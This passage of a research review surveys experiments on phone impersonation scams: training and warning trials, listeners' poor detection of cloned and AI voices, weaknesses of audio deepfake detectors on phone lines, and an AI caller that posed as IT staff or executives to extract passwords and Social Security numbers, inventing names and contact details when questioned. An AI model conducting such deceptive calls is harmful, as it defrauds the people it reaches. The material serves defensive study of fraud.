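The tests of the voice itself were inconclusive. A recorded human voice tricked 6 people and a synthetic one tricked 2, while a female synthetic voice tricked 10 and a male one tricked 2. Neither difference was statistically significant after the correction. The calls used fixed messages from 2017 that could not answer questions, so the results are weak evidence about current AI callers or clones of a voice the target knows.

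### Why people disbelieved the calls

Twenty-seven people gave a reason for not believing the message, and some gave more than one. The counts below group the reasons Tu and colleagues list for each kind of call.

| Reason for disbelief | IRS calls | University calls |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation would not make a call like this | 10 | 6 |
| Not a university number | 0 | 3 |
| Already aware of such scams | 2 | 0 |
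| Would never enter a Social Security number on an incoming call | 1 | 1 |
| Should have asked for the complete Social Security number | 0 | 2 |
| Indian accent | 2 | 0 |
| Synthetic voice | 0 | 1 |
| No name given for the charge | 1 | 0 |
| Did not sound legitimate | 1 | 0 |

More than half of the 30 reasons were beliefs about procedure, and three concerned the accent or synthetic quality of the voice. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to detect impersonators without judging how they sound, but the comments exclude people who recognised the scam and hung up. The survey followed the request for digits, so everyone who explained why they were not convinced had already typed something. Some said they had entered false numbers. Others may have thought of their reasons only after learning that the call was a test.

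A belief about procedure can also be wrong. Two people who heard the payroll message were suspicious because they were asked for only the last four digits, and they thought a real payroll office would have requested the complete number. Tu and colleagues infer that both might have given the whole number to a caller who asked for it. Two others, who had believed the payroll calls, were reassured by the same detail. None of the four was comparing the call with a rule that the university had published. Without such a rule, people guess what the procedure is, and an impersonator only has to do what they expect.

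### Live callers and students who expected a call

Unlike a recording, a live caller can reassure a hesitant target. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson used live callers in *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers* and told participants that they would receive a scam call within the next three months. The participants were undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, with an average age of 19, and each received a $15 gift card.

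The callers claimed to be from the registrar, the parking office or the IT office, and asked for one piece of personal information. They used a real campus number, though not the number of the office they named. Of the 186 students who answered, 58 (31%) gave the information.

| Information requested | Students asked | Students who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 44 | 33 (75%) |
| Postal address | 33 | 17 (52%) |
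| Computer's IP address | 18 | 4 (22%) |
| Car licence plate number | 16 | 3 (19%) |
| Social Security number | 58 | 1 (2%) |
| Driver's licence number | 17 | 0 |

The overall rate depends heavily on what the callers asked for. Email addresses were usually easy to find in the public campus database, so giving one to a supposed member of staff was hardly a serious lapse. Without the requests for email addresses, the rate falls to 25 of 142 (18%), and without those for postal addresses as well, it falls to 8 of 109 (7%). The students were much more careful with information that could harm them, which is a reason not to assume that people who fall for a small request will agree to a large one.

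The single Social Security number here cannot be compared directly with the 31 possible victims of the payroll message at Arizona State, because Harris and colleagues asked for the full number rather than four digits, and their participants knew that a fake call was coming. The study's percentages also exclude anyone who did not answer the phone.

The success rate again depended on the pretext. The registrar pretext worked on 37 of 85 students, the IT pretext on 18 of 51, and the parking pretext on 3 of 50. Only 62% of the students who received the parking call owned or had use of a car. The parking callers also never asked for an email or postal address, which lowered their total, but the difference between the pretexts remained after statistical adjustment for the information requested.

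Harris and colleagues expected the students to become easier to deceive as the warning faded. Of the students called one to two months after the warning, 26 of 87 gave the information, compared with 32 of 99 called two to three months after it. The adjusted odds were almost identical, with a ratio of 1.02, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.44 to 2.39, so the longer delay could still have halved or doubled the odds. No student was called within the first month, when the warning would have been freshest, and there was no unwarned group, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning helped at all.

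One student, when asked for an IP address, replied, "So what do you need my IP address for again?" and then supplied it. The tax agency employees who couldn't find the caller in their address book had also complied despite their doubts. Targets in these experiments commonly doubt the request but often comply anyway.

The scoring probably underestimates what a skilled live caller could achieve. The callers had to follow a script, and the researchers counted an attempt as a failure if a student's questions forced the caller to depart from it significantly. A real impersonator or an AI caller could answer such questions freely. However, the genuine campus number made the calls more convincing than many real scams. The callers impersonated only campus offices because US federal law forbids impersonating government officials, so the students' behaviour is indirect evidence about calls from supposed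 police or tax officers.

### Older people and an agency that did not exist

Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, came closer to that situation by inventing an agency. In late 2021 they contacted 644 people in the Chicago area on behalf of a "US Retirement Protection Task Force", which supposedly handled files for Social Security and Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The participants had an average age of nearly 86 and belonged to a long-running study of ageing, but they had not agreed to this particular deception.

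Letters, and emails for those with an address on file, reported unusual activity on the person's account. A live caller then rang each participant up to twice to ask whether the activity was genuine. Altogether 203 people answered or rang the number in the letter or email, and the researchers divided them by how they responded:

- 97 people were sceptical and gave no personal information. They questioned the caller's intentions, for example, or asked what the task force was.
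- 106 people either raised no doubts or provided information. Nearly three-quarters of them gave personal details.

The second group was 16% of everyone contacted but 52% of those who spoke to the caller. Close to 5% of all participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Yu and colleagues consider their figures low, because a criminal would use the name of a real agency. That is plausible, since people have much more reason to ask what the organisation is when the caller names an invented agency than when the caller names the IRS.

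The people in the second group scored lowest on a measure of scam awareness. When the researchers left out participants with dementia, this difference remained, but the differences in general cognition and financial literacy were no longer statistically significant. This association does not show that raising someone's awareness would have changed the outcome. The participants were mostly white women with a college-level education, so they only roughly represent older Americans.

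Seventeen people rang the number in the letter or email, and 12 of them (71%) ended up in the second group, compared with about half of those who answered a call. The sample is small, and those who rang may already have believed the message.

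## Trials of training and warnings

In the telephone experiments, some people missed the signs of a fake, and others noticed something odd but complied anyway. Training might help people notice more, and a warning during the contact might help them act on their doubts. Employers and researchers have tested both ideas in large trials, but mostly with email. Few trials have used phone calls, and those were small.

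### Training for people who click

Many employers send fake phishing emails to their own staff. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake and gives tips for spotting the next fake. The security industry calls this embedded training.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre divided them at random into five groups of about 3,950 and sent each employee one fake phishing email in each of eight months in 2023. Employees who were fooled by an email then saw a page that depended on their group. Four groups each saw a different training page, with either fixed text or an interactive exercise, and either general advice or advice about that email. The fifth group, the control, saw only an error message.

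Employees in the training groups were 9.5% less likely to click than those in the control group, an average difference of 1.7 percentage points.

The choice of email affected how many people were fooled far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a fake notice about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about the vacation policy. An employer without a control group could therefore switch from a tempting email to a dull one and wrongly credit the training with the improvement. By the eighth month, 56% of the staff had clicked on at least one fake email.

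The result was weak partly because few people received much training. Only those who clicked saw the page, and more than half of the visits ended within ten seconds. The 1.7 points therefore measure what an employer gains from running such a programme, which may be less than a person gains from studying the material.

Employees who had completed an interactive exercise were later 19% less likely to click than others in the interactive groups. People who finish an exercise may already be more careful, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because those who finished a fixed page showed no such improvement. However, an interactive exercise takes more effort, so the people who finish one may still differ from those who finish a fixed page.

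The medical centre also requires an online security course every year. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those whose last course was more than a year old. Everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison, but the result is evidence against a large benefit that fades between courses. Earlier studies had found a fading benefit in quiz scores, which returned to their old level within four to five months.

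An earlier trial at a large company with logistics, finance and transport businesses had a worse result. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees for fifteen months, during which the company sent each of them eight fake emails. A random half saw a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the untrained half.

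The page may have given people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. This explanation is tentative because only 151 people completed the questionnaire. Reading the page was voluntary, so the trial did not test compulsory training.

According to Ho and colleagues, a later study by Lain and other colleagues found that embedded training had a small benefit, but emails that only warned staff of consequences for failing another test worked just as well. Reminding staff that phishing exists may therefore matter more than what the training teaches.

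### Relative and absolute falls in clicks

Both of the figures from UC San Diego Health describe a small benefit, but a relative figure can make a small benefit look large. The two measures are:

absolute fall = click rate without the measure − click rate with it

relative fall = absolute fall ÷ click rate without the measure

The table applies them to both trials. The rates for Lain and colleagues are clicks divided by emails sent, and those for Ho and colleagues are simple averages over the training groups.

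| Measure tested | Click rate without | Click rate with | Relative change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, all ten emails (Ho and colleagues) | 13.8% | 12.0% | −13% | −1.7 points |
| Training, login email only (Ho and colleagues) | 3.4% | 1.1% | −67% | −2.3 points |
| Training, traffic ticket email only (Ho and colleagues) | 20.4% | 18.3% | −10% | −2.1 points |
| Training (Lain and colleagues) | 5.2% | 6.1% | +16% | +0.9 points |
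| Short warning (Lain and colleagues) | 10.1% | 3.6% | −64% | −6.5 points |
| Detailed warning (Lain and colleagues) | 10.1% | 3.3% | −67% | −6.8 points |

Training prevented about the same number of clicks per hundred login emails as per hundred traffic ticket emails. This was a 67% relative reduction for the login email but only 10% for the traffic ticket email, because far fewer people clicked on the login email without training. A company that sells training could truthfully advertise the 67%, but that figure alone could mislead buyers about how many clicks training prevents.

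The published 9.5% differs from the 13% in the first row because it comes from a statistical model. The model adjusts for the type of email and each person's earlier clicks, and it leaves out the first month, when nobody had yet seen the training. Strictly, the 9.5% is a fall in the odds of clicking.

For an employer, the absolute figure is usually more informative. If 1,000 employees each received one of these emails, about 138 would click without training and about 120 with it. An attacker who needs only one password would probably succeed either way.

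### Warnings on the email itself

The warnings in the table had the largest effect in either trial. A random third of the employees saw a short banner above each fake email saying that it looked suspicious. Another third saw a banner that also listed reasons, such as a mismatch between the sender's name and address. The remaining third saw no banner. The group without a banner clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for the short banner and 1,289 for the detailed one. The difference between the two banners was not statistically significant.

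The banner in the experiment was more reliable than a real one would be, because the company put it on the fake emails but not on genuine emails that its filter had found suspicious. It therefore produced no false alarms, and Lain and colleagues acknowledge that employees could have learned that it always meant a fake, or even an exercise. A real filter would also mark some genuine emails, and people might then take its warnings less seriously.

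### Lessons for the public

Outside the workplace, practice with fakes has produced better results than general advice. In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) randomly divided 3,000 people in India into three groups. One played a 15-minute game about scammers' tactics, including false claims of authority. Another watched awareness videos and read safety tips, and the third played an unrelated game. Everyone then saw five scams and five genuine offers.

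People who had played the scam game recognised scams best, and their improvement lasted at least 21 days. The researchers retested only the game and advice groups, so the later result cannot be compared with an untreated group. Both groups also became more suspicious of genuine offers, such as cashback rewards, but this effect had disappeared by the second test. Researchers who test training only on scams would miss this rise in false alarms and could mistake general distrust for skill.

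Roy and colleagues also cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Bullee and Junger, which found that awareness campaigns generally work less well than interactive and targeted methods.

One experiment dealt directly with impersonation of officials. Clifford Robb and Stephen Wendel's *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams* randomly assigned a national US sample to four programmes, ranging from general tips to practice with fake messages. The Center for Retirement Research's *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes* describes the practice as successful, but adds that the researchers did not know whether it would work as well for text messages as for emails; phone calls differ from emails even more.

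A randomised trial by DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024), *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization*, measured actual fraud. Postal inspectors wrote to older Americans who had paid a mail scam, told them so, and explained how to spot the next one. Some recipients got five more mailings, and a control group got nothing. The letters significantly reduced repeat victimisation. That is better evidence of protection than a quiz score, but a letter telling someone they have already paid a scammer is much more personal than a general lesson.

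### Warnings during a phone call

In *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, Sharevski, Evans and colleagues (2024) tested spoken warnings on 36 legally blind and 36 sighted people. The participants had signed up for an interview about unsolicited online communication. The day before the interview, the researchers called them without notice and played a recorded scam, which either offered a lower interest rate or claimed there was a legal action against their Social Security number. The recording asked them to press 1.

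A third of each group heard no warning. Another third first heard a short warning that said the call was probably a scam and advised them to hang up. The rest heard a contextual warning, which added a rule about what banks or government agencies never do. The table combines the two scams, so each row describes 12 people.

| Participants and warning | Voicemail | Declined | Answered and hung up | Pressed 1 |
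|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, no warning | 4 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Blind, short warning | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Blind, contextual warning | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Sighted, no warning | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sighted, short warning | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sighted, contextual warning | 7 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Sharevski and colleagues conclude that the warnings work, but these counts cannot show that. Nobody without a warning pressed 1, so the warnings could not have reduced compliance. Most of the participants who answered and heard a warning said it was why they hung up, but all seven unwarned participants who answered also hung up.

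Both people who pressed 1 had heard the contextual warning about Social Security. One pressed it by accident while using a screen reader, and the other wanted to keep the scammer busy and away from more vulnerable people. With such small groups, these two cases are not evidence that warnings do harm.

The contextual warning also said that government agencies never discuss legal matters by phone. This claim is broader than what the agencies themselves promise and could make people distrust real officials.

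In a Korean experiment reported in *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured listeners' suspicion throughout a simulated call from a false prosecutor. The 98 participants knew that the caller might be a scammer. One group received no warning, and another received a single alert when the caller asked for financial information. For the third group, an AI system predicted at each stage what the scammer would say next, so that listeners could see the predictions come true.

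Kim and colleagues report that the repeated predictions raised suspicion and that the single alert made no significant difference. Their averages suggest a smaller contrast between the two, since suspicion at the final stage averaged 5.73 with the predictions, 5.63 with the single alert and 4.43 with neither. The single alert came only at the fourth of five stages, so a comparison over the whole call includes three stages before that group received it. The experiment did not test whether suspicious listeners would have refused to pay.

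The same researchers tested how well AI models could tell fake prosecutors from legitimate police officers issuing a summons. The best model wrongly flagged roughly 2% of the genuine conversations. Even that could be too many, because if 10 of every 1,000 calls were fake, the model would give about 20 false alarms and at most 10 correct warnings.

A warning also has to come before the target pays or gives information away. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether software can predict that harm at each turn of a call, with a strict limit on false alarms. Its 5,645 calls are synthetic, so the benchmark does not measure how people respond to warnings.

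### A rule that needs no judgement

Targets who have been trained or warned must still decide whether a particular contact is fake. Someone who followed a fixed rule, such as never acting on an incoming request, would not have to make that decision, so a convincing voice would make no difference. None of these trials assigned people to follow such a rule.

Fifteen of the 72 participants told Sharevski and colleagues that they never answer calls from unfamiliar numbers. They chose this habit themselves, so their experience cannot show what would happen if an employer or a bank told everyone to adopt it.

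People can also break a simple rule, as the tax agency staff did when they changed their passwords because a fake helpdesk asked them to. When people have to remember a rule under pressure, they still have to decide whether the caller is an exception.

Technology can enforce some rules. Ho and colleagues suggest that employers may get more for their money from password managers, which fill in a password only on the correct website, and from hardware security keys. A password manager doesn't stop anyone from reading a password aloud over the phone, but a hardware key offers better protection against phone scams because it has no code to read out.

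### From email to live calls

People can reread a suspicious email, check the sender's address and come back to it later, but a caller expects an immediate answer. Some lessons from phishing courses, such as checking where a link leads, don't help on a voice call, though knowing how an authority behaves helps with both emails and calls.

Kim and colleagues note that scammers may respond to an alert about a fake prosecutor with legal threats or forged court documents. A warning banner that works on email may therefore be less effective during a live call, when the scammer can explain it away.

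In another respect, email may be a harder test than a phone call, because a click takes a moment, whereas reading out account details gives the target time to stop. Lain and colleagues found that more than a quarter of clicks led to no further dangerous action, such as entering a password. Click rates may therefore overstate how many people would complete a harmful request by phone.

Some of these differences could make training more effective against phone calls and others could make it less effective, so the 1.7-point result from UC San Diego Health is not an estimate for calls. Given that result, though, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that a similar course would stop vishing.

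### Whether training raises reporting

Security teams can reasonably reply to the disappointing click rates that no filter catches everything and that an employee who reports a fake can protect the others. At UC San Diego Health itself, even a filter with a 99.9% success rate could let through about 15,000 potentially malicious emails a month, according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025).

Employees can help detect phishing by reporting it. In a fifteen-month study, Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes, and employees kept reporting throughout the study. In the last five months, their reports would have exposed 252 real phishing campaigns soon after they began.

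There is much less evidence that training causes people to report more. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 fake campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff. After an employee clicked and saw the training page, the chance of reporting the next fake rose by about 0.8 percentage points, a modest gain compared with the average reporting rate of 5.6%. The chance of clicking again also rose, by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 points.

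Everyone who clicked was sent to the page, so Hydari and colleagues could not separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of clicking. The page's design seems to matter, since pages that explicitly urged people to report largely removed the rise in clicking. But the university did not assign the designs at random, so other differences between the campaigns may have contributed.

Reporting a suspicious phone call protects others less than reporting an email, because a security team can delete the email from other inboxes before anyone opens it but cannot stop a call already under way. A prompt report can still help people the impersonator has not yet called if a warning reaches them in time, which seldom happened in the Arizona State University experiment.

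## Experiments with cloned voices and AI callers

The callers in the telephone experiments were live people or fixed recordings. Researchers have since asked listeners to tell AI voices from human ones, cloned the voices of participants' relatives and friends, and had an AI caller hold whole conversations. People are poor at telling the voices apart, and recognizing an AI voice protects them less than one might expect.

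### How to measure whether listeners can tell

Accuracy alone can mislead. A suspicious listener who calls every voice AI will be right about all the AI voices and wrong about all the human ones. Psychologists separate hearing from guessing with a measure called d' (read "d-prime"), which combines two rates:

hit rate = AI voices labelled AI ÷ all AI voices

false alarm rate = human voices labelled AI ÷ all human voices

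d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve that has the given share of the curve's area below it. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A listener who labels 84% of the AI voices and 16% of the human voices as AI therefore has a d' of about 2. A listener who labels 84% of both as AI has a d' of 0, because the answers don't depend on whether the voice is AI or human. For a listener who hears equal numbers of each and doesn't favour either answer, a d' of 0 means 50% correct, 1 means 69% and 2 means 84%.

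### Scam recordings in generic AI voices

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 scam recordings to 22 adults in the United States. The four scripts were about a bank account, a tax office, a lottery and a prize. Each script had a calm and an urgent version, and each version was recorded once with a man speaking and once with an AI voice. After each clip, the listeners answered "AI", "human" or "uncertain", rated their confidence and gave their reasons.

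The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, and their d' was close to zero. Bhatti and colleagues call this worse than guessing, but they scored "uncertain" as a wrong answer. Someone who chose "uncertain" for a quarter of the clips and guessed at random between real and fake for the rest would also score 37.5% on average. The d' supports the more modest conclusion that these listeners could not hear the difference.

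With the bank script, 16 of the 22 participants mistook the calm AI voice for a human, and 15 mistook the urgent human voice for AI. People who judge callers this way will trust fake callers and distrust genuine bank staff.

Many listeners treated an "um", a pause, a stumble or an audible breath as a sign of a human speaker. The researchers had scripted the same hesitations for both kinds of voice, so these could not help listeners tell them apart. The experiment therefore can't show how informative hesitation is in ordinary speech, but an impersonator could also script it. Listeners also took expressive voices for human and flat ones for AI, although some of the human speakers had read in a monotone. The nine of the 22 listeners who had taken part in security awareness programmes got 6.4 clips right on average, compared with 6.0 for the whole group.

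The sample is tiny, and with only two AI voices, a different pair might have produced a different result. The voices were generic, not clones of particular people. The clips lasted 10 to 15 seconds, so nobody could ask a question or notice a strange answer. However, the listeners knew that some voices were AI and were trying to spot them, unlike most targets of real calls.

### Clones of particular people

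Listeners did better in earlier studies. In an online survey for *Hello, It's Me* (2021), synthetic speech did not consistently fool people. Three studies published between 2022 and 2024 found that listeners were 70% to 80% accurate, including 73% in the large evaluation by Warren and colleagues (2024). According to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), none of them used the best commercial voices of the time.

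Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and played short clips to 604 listeners. About half of the listeners heard clips one at a time and said whether each was real or AI. They correctly labelled 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, a d' of about 0.7. They were less accurate than listeners in the earlier studies, which may be because the technology has improved, but the speakers and clip lengths also differed.

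The other listeners heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking, without being told that AI might be involved. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered "same person" for 83% of the pairs, compared with 11% when the clips came from two real people with similar voices. The clones had therefore captured something specific to each speaker. However, these listeners were comparing strangers' voices, and someone who knows the speaker well may notice more.

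*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared voice clones with generic AI voices. In each of two experiments, 50 listeners heard 40 human voices mixed with 40 AI voices. Their average d', a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 1.30 for generic voices. For clones it was 0.10, which was not significantly different from zero, the score expected from guessing. In a third experiment that mixed all three kinds of voice, listeners judged 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices to be human. The paper reports a d' of 2.93 for generic voices in that experiment, but the listeners' answers imply about 0.9. This discrepancy does not affect the result for clones.

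Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and hesitations from every recording, both human and AI. This may be one reason their listeners did worse with clones than the listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues.

The better score for generic voices offers little reassurance to someone who receives a call from a supposed police officer, because the impersonator can use a cloned voice instead. If the target has never heard the real officer, a clone of any stranger's voice will do.

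Hearing clones also made listeners more likely to mistake real voices for AI. Listeners judged the human recordings to be human 81% of the time when these were mixed with generic AI voices, but only 62% of the time when the same recordings were mixed with clones. People who know how good clones are may therefore raise more false alarms about genuine officials.

Lavan and colleagues asked listeners how dominant and trustworthy each voice sounded before the listeners knew that any were AI. Generic AI voices scored 58 out of 100 for dominance, against 40 for human voices, and were rated slightly more trustworthy than human voices. Cloned voices also sounded more dominant than human ones, but by a smaller margin. A dominant voice may help someone pose as an authority, but the experiment did not test whether listeners would obey one.

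### Practice, familiarity with AI and longer conversations

Brief practice does not seem to help people tell AI voices from human ones. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, tested 30 Mandarin speakers before and after about 12 minutes of listening to voices correctly labelled "human" or "AI". After the practice, the listeners' brains responded differently to the two kinds of speech, but their answers hardly improved. The two kinds of speech therefore do sound different, and longer training might teach people to use the difference, but this has not yet been shown.

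In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) presented recordings or transcripts of scam calls to 4,100 US adults. Frequent users of AI were no better at recognising it than people who never used it, according to the researchers' own summary of the study, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*.

The summary gives an accuracy of 70% for AI voices, but participants recognised human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time, depending on the recording. If those who failed to do so thought the caller was AI, d' was between −0.2 and 0.4. People who heard a scam apparently tended to assume that the caller was a machine, whatever the voice was like.

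| Study and type of AI voice | AI voices labelled AI | Human voices labelled AI | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues, generic | 59% | 19% | 1.30 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 42% | 38% | 0.10 |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 61% | 33% | about 0.7 |
| Heiding and colleagues, scam callers | 70% | up to 54–76% | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| Bhatti and colleagues, generic, scam scripts | not published | not published | near 0 |

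The d' values for Barrington and colleagues and for Heiding and colleagues are calculations from the average rates; the others are published figures.

A longer conversation might help listeners judge a voice. Barrington and colleagues found that people were more accurate on longer clips and on clips in which the speaker talked freely instead of reading aloud. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. The unscripted clips were often longer as well, so the follow-up could not separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech.

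Barrington and colleagues suggest that targets ask open-ended questions to keep the caller talking. They tested only recordings in which clones repeated a real person's words, so their results don't show whether the advice works on an AI caller that composes its own replies. Following the advice also gives a persuasive caller more time with the target. Someone suspicious enough to test the caller would be safer hanging up and ringing the authority the caller claims to represent.

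### Automatic detectors on telephone audio

Software can detect differences between real and cloned voices that people miss, but a telephone line removes some of them. The network compresses speech with a codec, which encodes sound in fewer bits to save capacity, and older lines also cut off the high and low frequencies.

Developers often report a detector's equal error rate, which is the share of AI speech it misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same share of human speech. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, tested a simple detector that uses 36 measurements of the sound. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the codecs differed from those in its training data. With only four measurements, the rate rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, but ended up almost as high.

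An error rate of 23.5% would make the detector hard to rely on. In the earlier example of an office with 900 genuine and 100 fake contacts, it would flag about 77 fakes and 212 genuine callers if all the fakes used AI voices and none of the genuine callers did. Only 27% of the flagged callers would then be fake. More complex neural detectors are more accurate, but the test speech came from a 2021 collection, and current AI voices may be harder to detect.

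Compression can also lead detectors to mistake human speech for AI speech. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that detectors made more errors as codecs used fewer bits. With two of the newer codecs, which use neural networks to rebuild the sound, detectors mainly failed to recognise genuine speech. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) identifies a likely reason. Developers often train detectors on real speech that has passed through such a codec, and label it fake because AI voices go through a similar final step. A detector trained this way may flag a genuine voice message because the messaging app compressed it.

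Poor connections also make fake speech harder to detect. *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that the usual measurements of real and fake speech overlapped almost completely in the worst transmission conditions tested. The paper's own method separated the two much better, so detectors may still improve.

Buyers can't yet rely on published scores to choose a detector for phone calls. Most evaluations use a handful of laboratory datasets that do not reflect real conditions, according to *AUDDT* (2025), which introduces a tool for testing detectors on 31 datasets. Podonos, a company that runs an independent benchmark, has prepared two telephone versions of its 4,524 clips, using codecs from landlines, mobile networks and internet calls. It had published no telephone results when *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake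 Detection Benchmark* (2026) appeared in November, and the ranking in that title is for ordinary audio. The benchmark reports missed fakes and false alarms separately, which is more useful to a bank or a police force than a single accuracy figure.

AI companies could make detection easier by adding an inaudible watermark to the speech they generate, similar to the machine-readable marks that EU law now requires. Barrington and colleagues point out that scammers would then switch to a service that doesn't add one. A missing watermark would therefore be weak evidence that a caller's voice is real.

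Even a perfect detector would only establish whether the speaker is a machine, not whether the call is honest.

### When a familiar voice asks

In *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, Sharevski and colleagues (2025) recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends and cloned the voice of one person in each pair. The other person then received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted.

The combination was highly persuasive and led people to go along with the request. Participants thought it would work particularly well in a family emergency, such as an arrest or a car accident. They saw no immediate defence except agreeing on a code word in advance.

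The study had only seven pairs and was designed to explore people's experiences, so it can't provide a success rate. The familiar voice and the trusted number were always used together, and either one alone might have been enough to convince people. In the Arizona State University experiment, adding a familiar caller name made no statistically significant difference, but the name was that of an invented department rather than a relative.

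The same problem arises at work when an employee gets a call in a director's cloned voice from the director's spoofed number. People normally recognise callers by their voice and number, but here both are fake and appear to confirm each other.

### An AI caller that conducts the conversation

Unlike a cloned recording, an AI caller can answer questions. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) had an AI caller named ViKing telephone 240 people. Each participant played a secretary at an invented company and had a list of its public and confidential information. They had agreed to take part in studies that involve deception, but did not know that the callers were AI or what the calls were for.

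Each participant received three calls in random order. Two were harmless enquiries, for instance from a courier. In the other, the AI caller posed as the head of a partner company asking for the chief executive's direct number, IT support asking for the secretary's password, or the personnel department asking for a Social Security number. All the information was fictitious.

The researchers ran the experiment in four rounds of 60 people and gave each round a stronger warning than the last.

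| Instructions to participants | Gave the chief executive's number, of 20 | Gave Social Security number, of 20 | Gave password, of 20 | Total, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 18 | 14 | 14 | 46 (77%) |
| Also, don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 17 | 10 | 8 | 35 (58%) |
| Also, examples of what not to give | 8 | 8 | 7 | 23 (38%) |
| Also, the company has suffered such attacks by phone | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 (33%) |

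Of the 240 participants, 124 gave the information away. Warnings made this less likely, but a third of the people who received the strongest warning still did.

The general warning reduced disclosure of passwords and Social Security numbers, which most people already know are sensitive. It had almost no effect on disclosure of the chief executive's phone number, which fell from 17 of 20 people to 8 only when the instructions listed direct phone numbers among the things to withhold. This suggests a rule works better when it names the forbidden item, because people then don't have to decide what counts as confidential. The evidence is tentative, because each figure comes from 20 people and the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the rounds.

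The warnings also caused false alarms. In the later rounds, some participants refused to give harmless callers even public financial information, or passed the callers on to a colleague. Figueiredo and colleagues don't report how many did so, so readers can't compare the false alarms with the disclosures that the warnings prevented.

Of the 116 people who did not disclose the information, 48 neither accepted nor flatly refused the request. They suggested transferring the call to a colleague or asked the caller to email the company, and the AI caller hung up. A secretary can redirect a caller this way without accusing anyone of lying. Whether this exposes an impersonator depends on the colleague, who may approve the request, like the tax agency managers who told their staff to go ahead.

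With the strongest warning in place, a professional security tester who asked for the Social Security number got it from 10 of 20 people, only slightly more than the AI caller, which got it from 8 of 20. The sample is too small to rule out a real advantage for either.

### Recognising the machine and complying anyway

After the calls, Figueiredo and colleagues told the participants that the callers had been AI and asked how realistic they had seemed. About 63% rated the experience as comparable to or better than an ordinary phone conversation, but 82% said they had suspected an AI immediately or after a few exchanges. They mentioned unnatural speech, long pauses, and replies that began before they had finished talking.

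If 197 of the 240 people suspected AI early and 124 disclosed the information, at least 81 must have done both. The true overlap is uncertain because people may exaggerate their earlier suspicions once they know the caller was a machine, and because they gave one answer for all three calls. But the result fits the other experiments, in which targets doubted the caller and still complied. A secretary might also have reasonably assumed that IT departments use automated callers.

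Participants who found the voice more realistic were more likely to have disclosed the information, but the association was weak (a correlation of about 0.2). They rated the voice afterwards, so having been deceived may have affected their ratings.

The audible faults are also a poor basis for future advice. ViKing used a language model from 2023, and the silence before a reply averaged more than 2.1 seconds in a quarter of its calls. Faster systems shorten the silence, and a bad line can cause a similar delay in a call from a real person.

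Some of ViKing's mistakes were factual. When one participant asked whether it knew the chief executive's name, ViKing made up a name and a history of meetings, and the participant hung up. Asking something only a genuine caller would know can therefore expose an impersonator, unless the answer is on the company's website. When other participants asked for contact details, ViKing made up an email address and a direct telephone number.

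Figueiredo and colleagues also found that longer calls were less likely to succeed, and suggest that the extra time gives the target more chance to notice the deception. The causation may run the other way. The AI caller was designed to end the conversation once it had the information, so success made calls shorter.

The role play limits how far these rates apply to real life. Participants had nothing of their own to lose, and a secretary's job is to help callers, so they may have shared information more freely than they would share their own bank details. On the other hand, they could look at the company information and their instructions throughout the call, and they did not face the fear that a supposed police officer can create.

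### The story, the stakes and the cost

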